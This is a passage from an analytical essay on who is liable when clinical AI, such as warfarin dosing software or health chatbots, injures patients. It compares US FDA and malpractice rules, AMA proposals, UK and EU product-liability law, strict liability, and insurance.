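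Neither experiment was much like a trial, since the participants did not hear rival experts for days or argue with eleven other jurors. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers settle them partly by guessing what a jury would do. Doctors who hear about these results may also start ordering a second scan whenever the software flags something.

### Software that a clinician can check for herself

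Whether the FDA examined the software before the injury depends on a test that Congress wrote into law in 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
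4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on how it applies these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version excluded software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA still doubts that a clinician has time in an emergency to independently review the basis for a recommendation.

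A warfarin program that showed the nurse its formula, the readings it had used and the research behind it might qualify for the exemption. The developer of an opaque machine-learning model would find it harder to show that the nurse could review the basis for a dose. The new allowance for single recommendations may not help either developer much, because competent clinicians might choose different doses, with one raising the dose by 5% and another by 10%. The exemption would no longer apply if the clinic connected the software directly to the patient's phone.

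The fourth condition is similar to checkability, but it concerns what the software shows, not how much time the clinic gives the nurse to review it. If she has forty proposals waiting, she may be legally able to review every recommendation but in practice review none. The developer can then point to its careful explanations and say the nurse was supposed to check.

Software exempt from FDA review can also perform poorly. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, it missed 67% of patients with the condition. Epic offered it as decision support, so the FDA had not cleared it and each hospital had to evaluate it alone. Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that federal regulators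 never review the vast majority of medical AI. He also considers full FDA review too slow and expensive for many of these products.

### When a chatbot advises the patient directly

If the patient had asked a chatbot about her dose and then increased the dose herself, there would be no clinician or hospital to sue. Malpractice law requires a relationship between a professional and a patient, and courts have not treated a chatbot as a professional. Her claim would be against the chatbot's company, for negligence or a defective product.

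Such a claim now has some chance of success. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies over the death of her teenage son, who had used its chatbots heavily. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design had caused the death.

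A patient with a warfarin injury would have an advantage over someone who sues a clinic, because her conversation with the chatbot is on record and nobody would have to remember whether it asked about new medicines. But the record may show that she never mentioned the antibiotic, or that the chatbot told her to call her clinic before changing anything. A jury could reduce her award for ignoring that advice, and in some states she would get nothing if it put most of the blame on her.

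OpenAI says its health product is not for diagnosis or treatment. A disclaimer like this is evidence of what the company intended, but it should count for less if the company knows that many people use the chatbot for those purposes. Manufacturers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a company should not be able to reduce its liability with a disclaimer that users ignore.

### What the AMA wants

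On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. The AMA argues there that physicians should not have to prevent AI from harming patients when so much of the system is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Tanner (2026) writes in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that accountability would fall on the party best able to prevent harm, as in the AMA's framework for AI agents.

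The American Medical Association (AMA) has wanted shared liability for some time. Its then president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, told Law360 that 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make physicians solely liable for harm from AI tools. He made a similar complaint about a federal rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms. He seems to have exaggerated what that rule does, since the AMA itself says it requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce harm from such discrimination.

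In the warfarin case, all three parties could have prevented the injury. The clinician could have asked about new medicines, the hospital could have given her more time, and the developer could have added a compulsory question. The developer's remedy was the easiest, because it would have had to write the question only once, while the clinician has to remember to ask it forty times a day. Under the AMA's principle, liability should therefore fall mainly on the developer. If the developer had included the question and the hospital had switched it off to save time, liability should fall on the hospital.

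The AMA's policy of 9 November is more one-sided. It calls for protection for physicians who decline AI advice, and for laws that protect physicians who use AI as intended when it injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, the policy would make a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product responsible for harm caused by the product's errors. It would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

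A developer could narrow the meaning of "as intended" by writing in its instructions that the clinician must verify every input before accepting a dose. The clinician in the warfarin case would then not have used the software as intended, and almost no one else with forty proposals to approve would either. Legislators could avoid this by protecting physicians who used the software in the way the developer could reasonably expect in a busy clinic.

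Bernstein's participants judged the radiologist harshly, which is a good reason to protect physicians who decline AI advice. But full protection would also cover a doctor who dismissed a correct alert without looking at the scan. A narrower law could provide that disagreeing with AI is not in itself evidence of negligence, and let the jury decide whether the doctor examined the scan carefully.

If physicians were protected both when they followed AI and when they ignored it, they would have less reason to think about its advice. The AMA represents physicians, and its proposals move the cost to others. Hospitals and device makers also look after their own interests. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Brian Anderson,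 who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told Newsweek's Tanner that health systems and the leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will be responsible for AI agents. He said the health system is responsible for now.

### Britain's "liability sink"

British doctors have similar worries. Medical Protection, a non-profit organisation that defends doctors and dentists against claims, warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for systems they barely control, an idea similar to Elish's moral crumple zone. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) describes the warning and the law behind it.

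Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but courts have held that software on its own is not a product under the act. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, took the same view in a draft statement on AI harms in early 2026, but thought the act would cover AI built into a physical product such as a smart fridge. By that reasoning, a patient injured by dosing software inside an insulin pump could claim under the act, while one injured by the same software on a hospital computer could not. This distinction is hard to justify, and the Law Commission plans to review product liability law.

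Without the act, the patient has to prove negligence. The taskforce sees an advantage in this, because a court can look at everyone involved and decide who owed the patient a duty, what standard they should have met and whether failing to meet it caused the harm. Phillips argues that a hospital's purchasing staff, for example, surely owe the patient some duty to assess a tool and keep monitoring it. But British courts have not yet applied negligence law to medical AI, so nobody knows what standard they will set. Courts often look to guidance from professional bodies, which gives those bodies a chance to say what a reasonable doctor should check before accepting AI advice.

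Public schemes pay the damages for most negligence in the National Health Service, so an NHS doctor is unlikely to pay the warfarin patient's damages with her own money. She may be more afraid of a General Medical Council investigation, which can end her career. Changes to product liability law would help patients and relieve the NHS of some costs, but they would not determine when the council should discipline a doctor for trusting software.

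### The EU's new product rules

The EU has chosen to make claims against developers easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI. The patient must still prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but courts can help her in several ways:

- They can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented a plausible claim.
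- They must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- They must presume a defect, or that it caused the injury, if she shows that this is likely and the technical complexity would make full proof excessively difficult.

The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. It also remains liable for defects that it introduces through later updates.

If the system is a machine-learning model, these rules could decide the case. The American patient might have to find the flaw in the model, while the European patient may only need to show that a flaw is likely. But the directive does not cover medical services, so national law still governs the European patient's claims against the clinician and the hospital. A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some of those claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it in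 2025.

The EU's AI Act is a safety law and does not provide compensation, but a company or hospital that breaks it will find it harder to defend itself against a patient's claim. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) warns that this requirement could increase the clinician's share of the blame without giving her real control, for example if a clinic gives each physician more patients because reviewing an AI system's output is quicker than examining a patient.

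Article 26 of the act also requires hospitals to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to Cognizant. Six months is a short time to keep evidence for a lawsuit. A patient recovering from a brain bleed may not see a lawyer for a year, and by then the hospital may have deleted the only record of what the software recommended. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, sensibly recommends time-stamped records that also show which version of the model was running.

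The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Medical devices are in the later group, so for more than a year and a half European patients will have stronger claims against developers without the records and oversight that the Act was supposed to guarantee.

Few countries have gone as far as the EU in setting liability rules for AI. In a World Health Organization survey of its European region, published in November 2025, fewer than one in ten countries had standards on who is liable when AI makes an error.

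### Should developers pay for every injury?

Some reformers would go further and make the developer pay whenever its software injures a patient, even if no one can find a defect. The patient would no longer need an expert on machine learning to prove one, and the developer would have a strong reason to correct the software, which it can do for every clinic at once.

The cost depends partly on how the law treats the alternative. Suppose dosing software seriously injures one patient in every 20,000 dose changes and clinicians working alone injure one in 10,000. Each injury costs $1 million. If the developer pays for every injury but only one in ten patients injured by a clinician ever gets compensation, the figures are:

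| | Harm per dose change | Compensation per dose change |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $50 | $50 |
| Clinician alone | $100 | $10 |

The software is twice as safe but costs $40 more in compensation per dose change, so a clinic that considers only its own costs might keep using the more dangerous option. One in ten is not too pessimistic a guess, since Russell Localio and colleagues found in 1991 that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals had filed a claim.

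The patients injured by the clinician bear the remaining $90 themselves, so the comparison counts against malpractice law as much as against strict liability. New Zealand avoids the difference with a public scheme that compensates people for injuries caused by treatment, regardless of fault. In return, they generally cannot sue for compensation. A similar scheme covering both clinicians and software would remove the clinic's reason to prefer the worse option. But if taxpayers covered the cost, developers would have less reason to improve their products, so the scheme would need to charge more to companies with poor safety records.

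Strict liability would also be hard on small developers and on those whose customers use the software badly. If the hospital switches off the question about new medicines, the developer cannot prevent the injury and may not know the risk exists. The developer would have to raise its price for every customer, including the careful ones, or refuse to sell to clinics it could not supervise.

A reasonable compromise would base liability on who controls the decision. If software sends doses directly to patients, the developer and the clinic that switched it on have jointly made the decision, and it is fair to hold them strictly liable, meaning that they pay without proof of negligence. If the software advises a clinician who has enough time and information to reject the advice, ordinary negligence law works tolerably well. Cases are harder when a clinician approves every dose but has no time to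 check them. The law should treat these as automated decisions, because otherwise a company could avoid strict liability by having someone click "approve".

At least one developer has voluntarily accepted such an arrangement. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye-screening software IDx-DR, carries malpractice insurance and assumes liability for injuries the system causes. The company can predict its losses fairly well because the software does one narrow task and has been tested in a clinical trial. Losses would be much harder to predict for a company whose chatbot answers any medical question.

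### Can insurance replace an answerable clinician?

If the aim is to compensate the patient, it may be better to hold an insured company liable than an insured doctor. American doctors often carry about $1 million of cover per claim, which may not pay for decades of care after a serious brain injury, while a company can buy much more. Anderson sees Doctronic's malpractice policy as a possible sign that more technology companies will accept a share of the liability.

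An insurer can also make software safer. Before covering the warfarin program, it could insist on a compulsory question about new medicines and ask for test results from several hospitals. It could then raise the premium if bleeding increased. Unlike a regulator, it would have its own money at stake, but only for injuries that lead to claims, and most injured patients never make one.

Insuring software is riskier than insuring doctors because one flaw can injure many patients at once. Suppose an insurer covers a million dose changes a year and expects 50 injuries, at $1 million each. If doctors make the changes and their mistakes are unrelated, the number of injuries will usually be between about 36 and 64. If one program makes them all, it might normally injure nobody but have a 1% chance each year of a bad update that injures 5,000 people. The expected number of injuries is still 50, but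 in a bad year the insurer owes $5 billion. It would have to limit its cover, charge far more or refuse to insure the program. Some insurers are already cautious about AI. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies.

A law that requires AI companies to have insurance should set a minimum amount of coverage for all claims from a single fault, as well as a minimum per patient. With only a per-patient minimum, payments to the first few hundred patients might use up the policy and leave nothing for the rest.

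An insurer can compensate a patient but cannot explain to her why her dose went up. The payment may even make an explanation less likely, because companies often settle on condition that nobody discusses the case. In New Zealand, an injured patient can get compensation from the public scheme and separately complain to a commissioner who investigates what happened. An American state could similarly have the company's insurer pay, and have a physician named by the clinic investigate the injury and answer to the medical board.

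The physician would also need to learn of injuries at other clinics. When an American insurer pays a malpractice claim for a doctor, it must report the payment to a national database that hospitals and licensing boards can search. There is no similar record of payments for software that falls outside the FDA's device rules. If the same program had already injured six patients in other states and the company had settled each claim quietly, the warfarin patient's clinic would have had no way to find out.
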